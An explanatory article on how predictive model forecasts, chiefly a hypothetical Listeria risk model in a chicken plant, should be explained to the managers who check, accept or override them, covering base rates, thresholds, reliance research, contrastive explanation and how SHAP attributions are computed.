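# Explaining Model Forecasts to Human Decision Makers in Food Safety and Other Safety-Critical Work

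## Forecasts, thresholds and the expert who decides

A predictive model is a computer program that uses existing data to estimate something not yet known. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will get worse, and food companies and inspectorates use them to estimate which products, premises or shipments will fail a test. *Artificial intelligence for food safety*, a literature review from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), found three main areas of use: scientific advice, inspection and border control, and the day-to-day operations of food safety authorities. In most of this work, a clinician, quality manager or inspector receives the model's output, the forecast, decides what to do, and remains responsible for the result. The problem of explaining forecasts is to work out what that person needs to know to use a forecast well and to recognise when to disregard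 it.

### A model for Listeria in chicken

*Listeria monocytogenes* is a bacterium that thrives in damp, dirty corners of food plants and can grow in a refrigerator. Cooking kills it, but sliced chicken and other ready-to-eat foods touch the plant's surfaces after cooking, and customers do not cook them again. Routine swabbing of the plant is therefore essential for finding and removing the source, according to *EnABLe*, a simulation study of Listeria in food plants. Infection is rare but often severe. Among patients infected outside outbreaks, 97.3% went to hospital and 15.6% died, according to *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses report* from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control.

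Suppose a plant that cooks, slices and packs chicken has a model that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that each batch contains Listeria. The model uses data the plant already records: recent swab results, temperature and humidity, when the crew last cleaned the line, and how people and carts moved through the room. It was fitted to past batches with known laboratory results. *Can AI Improve Food Safety?*, an article from the Institute of Food Technologists, describes a similar scenario in which an algorithm flags plant conditions that resemble those that preceded earlier trouble, even though no test is positive. In the article, food safety consultant Willette Crawford says of such a system: "It doesn't detect pathogens—it interprets signals that correlate with risk."

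The chicken model estimates whether the microbe is present, whereas the older discipline of predictive microbiology uses equations to estimate how fast a microbe grows at a given temperature, for instance when a truck's refrigeration fails. *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Listeria monocytogenes Growth* dates that discipline to the late 1980s and early 1990s.

"Contains Listeria" also needs a definition, since regulators use different ones. According to *Predictive Model for Listeria monocytogenes in RTE Meats*, the United States applies "zero tolerance" to ready-to-eat products, while the EU sets a limit of 100 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) per gram when the food is eaten. A model trained on one definition gives the wrong probability for the other.

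Most plants could not build a model as good as the chicken model today. Martin Wiedmann and YeonJin Jung of Cornell University say in IFT's *The Limits of Prediction* that forecasting is more feasible where large, structured datasets exist, as they do for Salmonella on raw poultry. They say a single ready-to-eat meat operation may not have enough data to forecast Listeria reliably. They do not consider current systems reliable enough to use as stand-alone early warnings.

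### From a number to an action

A plant needs a threshold to turn a forecast such as 0.12 into a recommended action. The threshold is the probability above which the plant acts, for example by holding the batch back from sale. A forecast above the threshold is a flag. A plant can have several thresholds, such as a low one for extra swabs and cleaning and a higher one for holding product. The manager then makes the decision and may depart from the recommended action, since he or she may have information that the model lacks.

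Food safety had a version of this division long before machine learning. FAO's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis*, written for the international food standards body Codex Alimentarius, separates risk assessment, which estimates the danger, from risk management, which weighs the options and chooses among them. The principles call for a "functional separation" of the two, partly to protect the science from the interests of those who must act on it. They also make the risk manager responsible for judging how uncertainty should affect the decision. The European Union's basic food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), uses nearly the same definitions and adds that scientific assessment sometimes cannot supply everything a decision needs. In a recent example of risk assessment, Chen, Pouillot and Van Doren (2025) estimated how different sampling plans for ready-to-eat foods change the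 number of Listeria infections among consumers. A risk manager would then have to decide whether a stricter plan is worth its price.

On these definitions, the chicken model supplies only part of a risk assessment. Codex defines risk as a function of the probability of harm to health and the severity of that harm. The model estimates the probability of contamination, but not the probability that someone falls ill or how severe the illness would be. Severity matters because a batch bound for a hospital kitchen deserves more caution than one bound for a sandwich chain. Choosing the threshold is part of risk management, so a software vendor who ships the model with a default of 0.5 has made a risk management decision, probably without realizing it.

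People also invent thresholds where nobody gave them one. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with food regulators in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. Officials received a risk score for each type of premises and divided 100 inspection batches among the types. They treated the graded scores as a yes or no, giving 13 to 15 batches to every type that scored above roughly 0.1 and none to the rest. Wholesale markets, at 0.18, received 14 batches, and farmers' markets, at 0.99, received 15. The paper's text and table disagree on several scores, but the pattern holds with either set.

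Those scores can also be mistaken for failure rates. Of the 15 batches from farmers' markets, 3 failed. The researchers had built the model to sort places into high and low risk, so a score of 0.99 did not mean that 99 batches in 100 would fail. Before comparing a number with a threshold, an expert has to know what it is a probability of, and whether such probabilities match observed frequencies (calibration).

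### Why most flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical year, the chicken plant produces 10,000 batches, of which 1% are contaminated. This 1% is the base rate, the frequency of the hazard before anyone looks at a forecast. The figure is realistic, since *Predictive Model for Listeria monocytogenes in RTE Meats* cites an EU figure of 1.3% for ready-to-eat poultry products. The model flags 90% of the contaminated batches and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

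Of the 100 contaminated batches, the model flags 90 and lets 10 through. Each of those 10 is a missed hazard. Of the 9,900 clean batches it flags 495, and each of those is a false alarm. The manager therefore sees 585 flags, of which 90 are right:

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

When 1% of batches are contaminated, a model that catches nine in ten of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean batches is wrong in about 85% of its flags, even when it is working properly. Clean batches outnumber contaminated ones by 99 to 1, so the small share that the model wrongly flags is still larger than the number of contaminated batches it catches. If 10% of batches were contaminated, the same model would be right in two flags out of three. At 0.1%, it would be right in fewer than one in fifty.

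Even experts find this hard. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical parallel. If 1% of the women screened for breast cancer have it (the base rate), and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, then only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. Physicians asked for that figure have often given 80% instead. Psychologists call this error base rate neglect.

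Overall accuracy is also misleading. The chicken model classifies 9,495 of 10,000 batches correctly, or about 95%. A model that never flagged anything would score 99% and miss every contaminated batch. Wiedmann and Jung warn more generally that a model can look highly accurate and still fail if it misses the event that matters.

Should the manager then ignore the flags? No, because the two errors do not cost the same. Write F for the cost of holding a clean batch, M for the cost of releasing a contaminated one, and p for the probability of contamination. Holding is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when

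p > F / (F + M)

If releasing an unsafe batch is 50 times as bad as holding a safe one, the threshold for holding a batch is a 1/51, or about 2%, chance that it is unsafe. Flagged batches, at 15% on average, are far above that threshold, and unflagged batches, at about 0.1%, are far below it.

The same arithmetic limits how cautious a plant should be. Suppose a lower threshold let the model catch 97 contaminated batches instead of 90, but raised false alarms from 495 to 1,485. The plant would catch 7 more contaminated batches and needlessly hold 990 more safe ones. That would be worthwhile if missing a contaminated batch were 200 times as bad as holding a safe one, but not if it were 50 times as bad. This ratio can't be calculated from the data, so someone has to decide how many needless holds are justified to prevent a case of listeriosis. That is a good reason to record the threshold and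 the name of whoever chose it.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is information about a forecast's inputs, reasons, reliability or limits, given with the forecast. For one batch of chicken, a forecast probability of 0.12 might come with this explanation: the main contributors are condensation above the slicer and two positive drain swabs this month; the humidity reading is missing; and the plant has not tested the model since it replaced the slicer. Many models provide no explanation. Wiedmann and Jung note that a model may flag elevated risk but be unable to explain why, leaving staff to investigate.

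A transparent model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a score sheet that gives two points for a positive drain swab and one for a late cleaning. The reasons for its forecasts are easy to state, but a reader cannot tell from the calculation alone how often those forecasts are wrong.

Auditability means being able to reconstruct how a decision was made from recorded inputs, versions and actions. An inscrutable model can be fully auditable if the plant logs everything, but even a one-page score sheet needs someone to keep the completed pages. The Codex principles already call for full documentation of both assessment and management.

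General disclosure describes the system as a whole. Crawford's list of what companies should be ready to explain is typical: intended use, inputs and outputs, decision thresholds, human oversight and validation. A quality manager needs all of this information before buying the system, but it helps much less in deciding what to do with a flagged batch because it is the same for every batch.

### Accepting, overriding and relying

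An expert checks a forecast by comparing it with evidence, such as by reading the swab records, inspecting the slicer or testing the product. The expert accepts the forecast by taking the action that follows from it and the threshold, and overrides by departing from the forecast or from that action. Releasing a flagged batch and holding an unflagged one are both overrides.

Researchers describe the results in terms of reliance, which is behaviour, as distinct from trust, which is an attitude. Over-reliance means following a forecast when it is wrong, under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance means following right forecasts and overriding wrong ones. For the chicken plant, with "right" and "wrong" applied to the flag or its absence, the cases are these:

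| Batch | Number in 10,000 | Manager follows | Manager overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, flagged | 90 | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: contaminated food ships |
| Clean, flagged | 495 | Over-reliance: clean food held | Appropriate reliance |
| Contaminated, not flagged | 10 | Over-reliance: contaminated food ships | Appropriate reliance |
| Clean, not flagged | 9,405 | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: clean food held |

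Over-reliance thus includes two mistakes with very different consequences, since one wastes a batch and the other may cause a death. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

Reliance is harder to measure than to define. If the manager already meant to hold the batch and the model agreed, nobody can tell whether she relied on it, as von Felten and colleagues point out. Experimenters therefore usually record a person's own judgement before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. They also found that 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, which seriously limits what the experiments can show about how inspectors behave.

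The definitions can also count a correct decision as over-reliance. By the table's count, the manager who holds all 585 flagged batches over-relies 495 times. Yet if she had no further evidence, and a wrongful release costs 50 times as much as a needless hold, she was right to hold every one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that reliance should be judged by expected payoff instead. They consider only cases where the person's own judgement differs from the model's recommendation, and compare how often the person follows the model with how often a perfectly rational decision maker with the same information would. Someone who follows it more often than that over-relies, and someone who follows it less often under-relies. They separately measure discrimination loss, which comes from following the model in the wrong cases. Two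 managers who each override one flag in ten rely on the model equally, but the one who overrides flags caused by a broken sensor should get better results than the one who overrides flags on the most urgent batches.

Guo and colleagues make the stronger argument, at least for judging a person's conduct. But their method requires a record of the person's unaided judgement and an agreed scale for how serious each kind of error is, and few plants have either. Counting by outcome requires only knowing the true state of each batch.

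### What is different about safety-critical work

Even that truth is often unavailable. Someone who follows a film recommendation soon learns whether it was any good, but a manager who destroys a flagged batch untested never learns whether the flag was right. If she releases an unflagged batch, a laboratory may test a few packs and find nothing even though another pack contains Listeria. Illness can take weeks to appear, by which time the patient has eaten many other foods. With one missed hazard among roughly 940 unflagged batches, she will mostly learn from experience that the model's all-clear is safe.

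Acting on forecasts can also remove the evidence against them. In the Hangzhou trial the officials sent no inspectors to fresh food stores, which had scored 0.04. That forecast got a test only because a comparison plan, drawn up without the model, sampled 23 batches there and found no failures. Supermarkets scored 0.01 or 0.02 and neither plan sampled them, so the trial gives no evidence on whether those forecasts were right. (The plan drawn up with the model found 11 failures in 100 batches and the other plan 9, a gap that chance could easily produce.)

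An error about one item can also affect others. Under EU food law, when part of a batch is unsafe, the whole batch counts as unsafe unless a detailed assessment finds no evidence that the rest is unsafe.

Finally, EU law places primary responsibility for safe food on the business that supplies it, and a particular person there signs the release and answers for the decision. The food safety litigator Bill Marler told IFT that a manufacturer in the United States is generally liable if its product caused harm, whether or not it used AI. Another food lawyer, Shawn Stevens, added that a flag may itself establish that the company knew of a danger, so a manager who wrongly dismisses one can expect scrutiny. He advises companies to treat the output as a hypothesis, investigate it as they would any other concern, and document what they find, which a manager can do only if the flag comes with something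 to investigate.

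## What an expert must know to check, accept or override a forecast

A manager needs different information to check a forecast, accept it or override it. To check it, she needs a list of the inputs behind it, so that she knows where to look. To decide whether to accept it, she also needs the model's past record, because the list doesn't show how often such forecasts have been right. To decide whether to override it, she needs to know whether the model took account of recent events, such as a pipe that burst this morning, which the past record doesn't show.

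### Checking

To check a forecast, an expert needs the values that went into the model, the date of each one, and a note of what was missing. Suppose the chicken model puts a batch at 12%, mainly because of two positive drain swabs. If both swabs were taken before a deep clean, the forecast doesn't account for the cleaning. Missing values can be just as misleading. Many programs replace a missing humidity reading with an average, so humidity can appear normal when the sensor has failed.

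She also needs something she can check in person. "Condensation above the slicer" is useful because she can walk over and look.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further and argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is a program that reports whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the program reports a path without showing it, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the program draws the path, she can check it in seconds and solve the maze herself only when the drawn path is wrong. Together they can then do better than either would alone (complementary performance), even if the program is less accurate than the person.

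Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier experimental results by whether the explanation let people verify the model's recommendation and whether the person and model together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Neither was true in 21 cases, and both were true in five, which involved maze solving, trivia and other question answering. The other three showed complementary performance without verification, but people did about as well with only a recommendation and a confidence score. Most of the explanations that failed listed or highlighted the inputs that had most influenced the model's recommendation.

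The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, in a paper that argues for the link, and the tasks differ as much as the explanations do. All five successes involve questions whose answers already exist, while the failures include forecasts of reoffending, loan repayment and stock prices. So the table may mostly show that forecasts are hard to verify, whatever explanation comes with them. Fok and Weld accept part of this, saying that verification has limits where chance helps decide the outcome.

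A batch of chicken falls somewhere in between. It is already contaminated or clean when the model runs, and a laboratory can test it. A positive result confirms a forecast of contamination, but a negative result from a few packs is only weak evidence against it. The same asymmetry applies to mazes, where a valid path proves that the exit is reachable but a faulty path does not prove that it is unreachable.

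The manager can more easily verify the inputs, but Fok and Weld describe two ways this can mislead her. A forecast can be wrong for a believable reason, as when there really is condensation above the slicer but the batch is clean. It can also be right for a bad reason, as when a high forecast depends on a broken humidity sensor but a dirty cart has contaminated the batch. If the manager finds the broken sensor, she has good grounds to disregard the forecast, but she has not learned that the chicken is safe.

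### Accepting

Often the manager has no time to check the forecast and must decide whether to follow the model. Fok and Weld propose that a person relies on a model appropriately when she follows it wherever she can expect it to do better than she would. They call this strategy-graded reliance. Like Guo and colleagues' standard of expected payoff, it does not count a sensible decision as a mistake just because it turned out badly.

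An expert who knows only a model's overall accuracy can either always follow its forecasts or never follow them. Neither policy can be more accurate than the better of the expert and the model working alone. She gains more from knowing where the model fails. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but goes wrong in snow. Experienced photographers recognise a snowy scene and set the exposure by hand.

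Suppose the chicken plant's records show that 30 of 400 past batches with forecasts between 5% and 10% were contaminated. That rate, 7.5%, is a good reason to take a forecast of 8% at face value. But suppose the plant replaced the slicer last month and has tested only 12 such batches since, all of them clean. Even if the true rate were still 8%, there would be a 37% chance of 12 clean batches in a row, so the tests provide almost no evidence about the new slicer. The manager therefore needs to know the number of similar cases as well as the rate, and somebody has to decide which cases count as similar.

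### Overriding

An override makes sense when the expert has information that the model lacks and that information is strong enough to move the probability across the threshold.

A quality officer at another plant receives a forecast that a batch has an 8% probability, p, of being contaminated. The numbers in this example are invented. Holding the batch costs 20,000 whatever its condition, and avoids a loss of 100,000 if it is contaminated. Holding is worthwhile when p × 100,000 exceeds 20,000, so the threshold is 20%. (The earlier formula, F / (F + M), gives the same result if M is the extra cost of releasing a contaminated batch instead of holding it, which is 80,000.) At 8%, the recommended action is to release the batch.

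The officer knows, however, that plumbers repaired a drain in the slicing room the night before. From the plant's files she works out that such repairs preceded 10% of contaminated batches and 2% of clean ones. The repair is therefore five times as likely if the batch is contaminated, a figure that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. To combine it with the forecast, she converts the probability to odds, multiplies, and converts back:

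Odds from the forecast: 0.08 / 0.92 ≈ 0.087

Odds after the repair: 0.087 × 5 ≈ 0.435

Probability: 0.435 / 1.435 ≈ 30%

The expected loss from releasing the batch has gone from 8,000 to about 30,000, and she holds it.

Now suppose the model already uses the maintenance record. The 8% then includes the effect of the repair, and without it the forecast would have been about 2%. The officer therefore counted the same evidence twice when she multiplied by five. The correct forecast is still 8%, and she should release the batch. The drain and the chicken are the same in both cases, so the right decision depends on whether the model uses the maintenance record, which she can learn only from whoever explains the forecast.

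Her calculation assumes conditional independence: among contaminated batches, repairs are equally common whatever the model's inputs were, and the same is true among clean batches. This assumption can fail even if the model never uses the maintenance record. Opening a floor drain may raise the humidity, which the model does use. If the officer compares only batches with the same humidity, she may find that a repair is twice as likely for a contaminated batch as for a clean one, not five times. The probability then rises to only about 15%, and she should release the batch. To cross the threshold from 8%, she needs evidence that is at least 2.9 times as likely for a contaminated batch as for a clean one.

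The officer also needs to know when the model's data was last updated. A model that imports the maintenance record at six every evening has no information about a repair at midnight, even though the record is one of its inputs. The officer may also doubt that the model learned much about repairs if its training data included only three. That would be a reason to distrust the 8%, but it would not justify multiplying it by five.

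Trained experts seem to make the double-counting error. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not, on average, improve the performance of professional radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the predictions and their own information. A list of the model's inputs could help experts account for this overlap, at least in a food plant. In radiology, the doctor and the model may both rely on the same image, so listing the image as an input would not help.

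Some overrides are also more reliable than others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, in clinical practice. Follow-up scans were more likely to confirm the radiologists' judgment when they diagnosed an embolism that the system had not detected than when they rejected one that it had. This may be because a radiologist who overrides an all-clear has usually seen signs of an embolism, while one who rejects an alarm has only failed to find them. The officer with the drain repair is in the stronger position, provided that her evidence is new.

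The calculation also shows a limit of Fok and Weld's argument that, for a single decision, whether a person can verify the answer matters more than faithfulness (how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed). This is plausible for checking a forecast, because if the manager tests a drain on the basis of an inaccurate explanation and the result is positive, she has still found the problem. But the argument is wrong for overriding a forecast, since an officer who reads, falsely, that the model ignored the maintenance record will hold a batch that she should have released.

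### Why this and not that

An officer who expected 30% and sees 8% will want to know why the number is not higher. Tim Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know, like this officer, why one thing happened instead of another. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving it closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since heat would explain both opening the door and turning on the air conditioning.

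"Why is this batch at 12%?" is ambiguous in the same way. The manager may be comparing the batch with the plant's normal 1%, with the next batch from the same line, or with the same line last week. The answer could be two positive swabs in the first case, an extra hour beside the slicer in the second, and a rise in humidity in the third. A list of everything that contributed to the 12% would include all three without showing which one answers her question.

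A contrastive answer can also be much shorter than a complete one. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) sets out Lipton's rule that the answer must name a cause of the fact (what happened) that has no counterpart in the history of the foil (the alternative). To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle and not a spider, an answer can mention the six legs and leave out the wings and eyes.

For overrides, the most useful foil is the expert's own expectation. An officer who asks "Why 8%, the day after a drain repair?" needs to know that the model does not use maintenance records. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) similarly argues for a foil that represents the decision maker's own reasoning. That reasoning can be difficult to find out. Miller concedes that asking people for their foil may not be feasible, and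 suggests that software could infer it from what is abnormal about the case. A plant could also use an ordinary day on the same line as the default foil.

Philosophers do not all accept the theory. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions about plain facts have no foil, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts perfectly well. This dispute matters less to a food plant than the limits of Miller's evidence, which is about how people explain things to each other. An answer that satisfies someone need not improve her decision. Miller finds, for example, that people get more from causes than from probabilities, but the officer needs a probability to compare with a threshold of 20%. The inputs to the chicken model are also signals that go along with contamination but do not necessarily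 cause it, so "because of the condensation" can sound like a finding about the plant when it only describes the model.

Miller also points out that when an explainer wants to win trust and the listener wants to understand, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve the explainer better. This is a hazard in safety work, because the listener is there to catch errors.

### The questions people ask

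Another approach is to collect the questions that users ask, as Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) did at IBM in *Questioning the AI* (this Miller is Sarah, not Tim). They started from the kinds of explanation that existing software could produce and worked out which questions each could answer. The resulting question bank had nine categories: the training data, the output, the model's performance, how it works overall, why it gave this result, why it didn't give another, what would happen if an input changed, what would have to change to get a different result, and what could change without affecting the result. They then interviewed 20 designers and related practitioners about the questions that users of their products asked. Of 170 such questions, 124 fitted the categories. The rest included questions about how a system changes over time and about other people's experience with it.

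The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top and said that these came up after surprises, as Miller's account predicts. They repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. The designers objected mainly to bare numbers such as an accuracy score, which users find hard to interpret and cannot act on. Users still wanted to know whether the performance was good enough for a particular purpose, so the low ranking is only weak evidence against the idea that experts need a model's record before they accept a forecast.

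Liao and colleagues had expected the people they interviewed to ask about a model's overall logic, but many only wanted to know its main inputs or whether it used a certain one. An expert deciding whether to override a forecast asks the same kind of question, such as "Does it include the drain repair?"

The researchers heard all of this second-hand, from designers at one company. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) went to users directly in a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. Nine doctors and research nurses imagined a system that would forecast events such as unplanned hospital admissions, and came up with 54 questions. One participant, who had worked extensively with AI, asked 12 of them, including which medical conditions the patients in the training data had. She wanted to understand the model's limits so that, when a forecast did not fit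 her clinical experience, she would know whether to "lean more of my own experience".

The number and range of questions people asked varied with their experience with AI, so a designer who gives users only what they ask for may leave out information they need. The interviews also cannot show whether better answers would have led to better decisions.

### Keeping up with a changing situation

Research on pilots and other operators starts from situation awareness, the person's picture of what is going on. In 1995 the human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory later applied these levels to automated systems. On their account, an operator should be able to see the system's actions and goals, the reasoning behind them,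 and the outcomes it projects, including how uncertain those outcomes are.

In the chicken plant, this would mean showing that the humidity is at 92% and rising, that condensation is therefore likely above the slicer, and that the next shift's batches will be at greater risk if nobody fixes the ventilation. Looking ahead is this account's most useful addition, because a manager has to decide about the line as well as the current batch. The account suits an aircraft or a patient in intensive care even better, because those change by the minute, while a batch in a cold store changes little. But a display could cover all three levels for everything in the model and still not show that the maintenance record is missing.

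### Time pressure, expertise and reversibility

How much of this an expert can use depends on the circumstances. Simkute's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, sets out a framework for designing explanations according to the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. She derived it from research on expert decision making and illustrated it with hypothetical scenarios from journalism, so its proposals still need testing on real decisions.

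Simkute reports that experts under time pressure tend to consider one option at a time and take the first acceptable one. They also tend to use every source they are given, even when there are too many. She therefore recommends a short display with further detail on request. A manager with a truck waiting needs the probability, the threshold, any missing inputs and one thing to inspect. The manager can learn which records the model uses, and where it has performed badly, before the shift starts.

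Experience changes what people can do with an explanation. Simkute describes weather forecasters who refused to use computer output that showed the main trends but left out the noise, because they relied on irregularities in the data to recognise what was happening. A manager with 20 years in the plant may likewise learn more from the full swab history than from a summary, although Simkute warns that experts can also be overconfident in their intuitions. Newcomers have less knowledge to check the model against. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians who were not radiologists depended more on the AI's output than radiologists did, and wrong predictions misled them more easily. A new employee may have no independent evidence for overriding a forecast, and may be better served by the phone number of a colleague who does.

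Many food safety managers will know a great deal about Listeria but be novices with SHAP, a widely used method that divides a forecast among its inputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists explore a dataset with SHAP. Novices let the SHAP charts guide their exploration and risked over-reliance, while experts used them selectively to test their own ideas. Yet the novices scored slightly higher on a quiz about the data and the model (81% against 74%), which Naqvi and colleagues attribute to their studying the charts more thoroughly. Evidently, someone can read an explanation well without knowing how far to trust it.

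Simkute treats the possibility of retracting or adjusting a decision as part of its risk. That possibility also affects how much the expert must know before she acts. In the earlier example of the batch with an 8% chance of contamination and no drain repair, the officer might also be able to delay the batch, at a cost of 2,000, while a laboratory runs a test that catches half of contaminated batches and never flags a clean one. If she releases the batch now, the expected loss is 8,000. If she delays it, there is a 4% chance that the test finds contamination and she holds the batch at a cost of 20,000, and a 4% chance that the test misses it and the plant loses 100,000. Including the cost of the delay, the expected loss is then 6,800.

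So the delay is worthwhile even though the forecast is well below the threshold for holding the batch. To justify it, she needs only a reason to look and an informative test. Shipping or destroying the batch is much harder to undo, so she has more reason to examine the model's record and check whether the forecast already includes her own evidence before doing either.

The table sets out what she needs for each act.

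| Act | Question | Information needed | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Are the inputs current and complete? | Values, dates, and a mark on missing or filled-in readings | She acts on an outdated or invented reading |
| Check | What can she inspect or test? | A specific place, record or sample | She follows or dismisses the forecast without evidence |
| Accept | How has the model done on similar cases? | The contamination rate and the number of cases, for batches like this one | She trusts the model on a machine or product where it has no record |
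| Override | Does the forecast already include what she knows? | An accurate list of inputs, with cut-off times and any related measurements | She counts evidence twice, or ignores evidence that is new |
| Override | Is her evidence strong enough? | The probability, the threshold and the costs behind it | She overrides on weak evidence, or follows the forecast despite strong evidence |

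## How the reasons for a single forecast are computed

The model produces only the probability. A separate program works out the reasons that a manager reads, for example that warm storage and positive swabs contributed most to the forecast. It usually does this by running the model many times on altered versions of the batch's data and recording how the forecast changes. These programs differ in what they alter and how they summarise the results, so two of them can give different reasons for the same forecast even when both work correctly.

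### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share of the forecast. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had devised in the 1950s for dividing a joint gain among the players of a game. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the formula with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which the profit rises when she joins the others, taken over all the groups she might join. In SHAP the inputs take the place of the employees, and the forecast takes the place of the profit:

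φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the forecast the program makes from only those inputs. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. If the inputs arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction in the first bracket is the chance that the inputs arriving before i are exactly those in S.

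Take a model with two inputs, storage temperature and earlier positive swabs, and these invented numbers. The average forecast is 2%. Knowing only this batch's temperature raises it to 4%, knowing only its swabs raises it to 3%, and knowing both raises it to 8%. There are two possible orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

Temperature: ½ × (4 − 2) + ½ × (8 − 3) = 3.5 points

Swabs: ½ × (3 − 2) + ½ × (8 − 4) = 2.5 points

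The manager sees a chart that starts at the average forecast, 2%, adds a bar of 3.5 points for temperature and one of 2.5 for swabs, and ends at 8%. The bars always sum to the difference between the average and the forecast, here 6 points, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain a forecast by adding up one number per input, only Shapley's formula has this property and two others: an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

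The longest bar in the chart suggests what a manager should check first, but the chart can mislead her if she finds a fault there. Temperature alone adds 2 points to the forecast, and swabs alone add 1. The other 3 points arise only when warm storage and positive swabs occur together, and the formula splits them equally between the two bars. Suppose the plant holds every batch with a forecast of 4% or more, and the manager discovers that the thermometer was broken. If she subtracts the temperature bar of 3.5 points from the forecast, she gets 4.5% and holds the batch. But the forecast from the swabs alone is 3%, so the recommended action is to release it. To find out what a forecast would be without a bad reading, she has to run the model without that reading.

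She also needs to know the units. Many models add up their evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), then convert the total to a probability. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which applies Shapley values to forecasts of complications during surgery, notes that attributions are on the scale of the model's output, whether log-odds or probability. A rise from 2% to 8% is 1.45 on the log-odds scale, so a bar of 0.9 for temperature would not mean 0.9 percentage points. The paper also sums the attributions of all features from one physiological signal instead of averaging them, since averages would no longer add up to the forecast's difference from the baseline. A plant whose humidity sensor supplies 24 hourly readings could likewise show their sum as a single bar.

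The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs make four groups, 20 make about a million, and 30 make more than a billion. Programs therefore use shortcuts, and Chen and colleagues distinguish 24 algorithms. Some work with any model but sample the groups at random, so two runs on the same batch can give slightly different bars. Others are much faster because they use the structure of a particular kind of model, such as one made of decision trees, and most of these involve no random error.

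### What stands in for a missing input

The formula requires a forecast based on the temperature alone, but most models can't run with the swab results left blank. The program has to fill in substitute values, and the attributions depend heavily on which values it uses.

One option is to compare the case with a fixed one, called the baseline. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary the results can be, using a model that takes a person's height, weight and gender, and a baseline that sets all three to zero. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 when the data codes men as 0, but −10 in an otherwise equivalent model when the data codes men as 1.

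A sensible baseline is better, but more than one baseline can be sensible. In the example above, suppose the manager compares the batch with another that was just as warm but had no positive swabs, and for which the model forecasts 4%. The swabs now account for all 4 points of the difference, and temperature accounts for none because it is the same in both batches. As in the earlier contrast between fact and foil, the baseline is the foil. If a chart has no stated baseline, the manager has to guess what the batch is being compared with.

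Programs often average over many past batches instead of choosing a single baseline. They can do this in two ways, which differ when inputs move together, as humidity and condensation do. The marginal method fills in missing values at random, regardless of the known values. It may therefore run the model on a batch with 92% humidity and a dry ceiling, a combination that the plant has never recorded and on which the model's output means little. The conditional method fills in only values that are likely given the known ones. This keeps the test cases realistic but also gives credit to inputs that the model never uses. If humidity drives the forecast, learning that there was condensation makes high humidity more likely, so condensation gets a share of the credit even if it isn't one of the model's inputs.

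With real data, the conditional method can give credit to inputs the model did not use. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index. The method still ranked body mass index as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a simple model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients. The model ignored seven of its ten available inputs, but a version of the conditional method gave all seven a share of the credit. That version was also very sensitive to noise. When they changed every measurement by a tiny random amount, all ten inputs received identical shares, because no two patients had exactly the same value for any input and any single value was therefore enough to identify the patient and the forecast. Smoothing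 the data reduces the problem, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how much to smooth.

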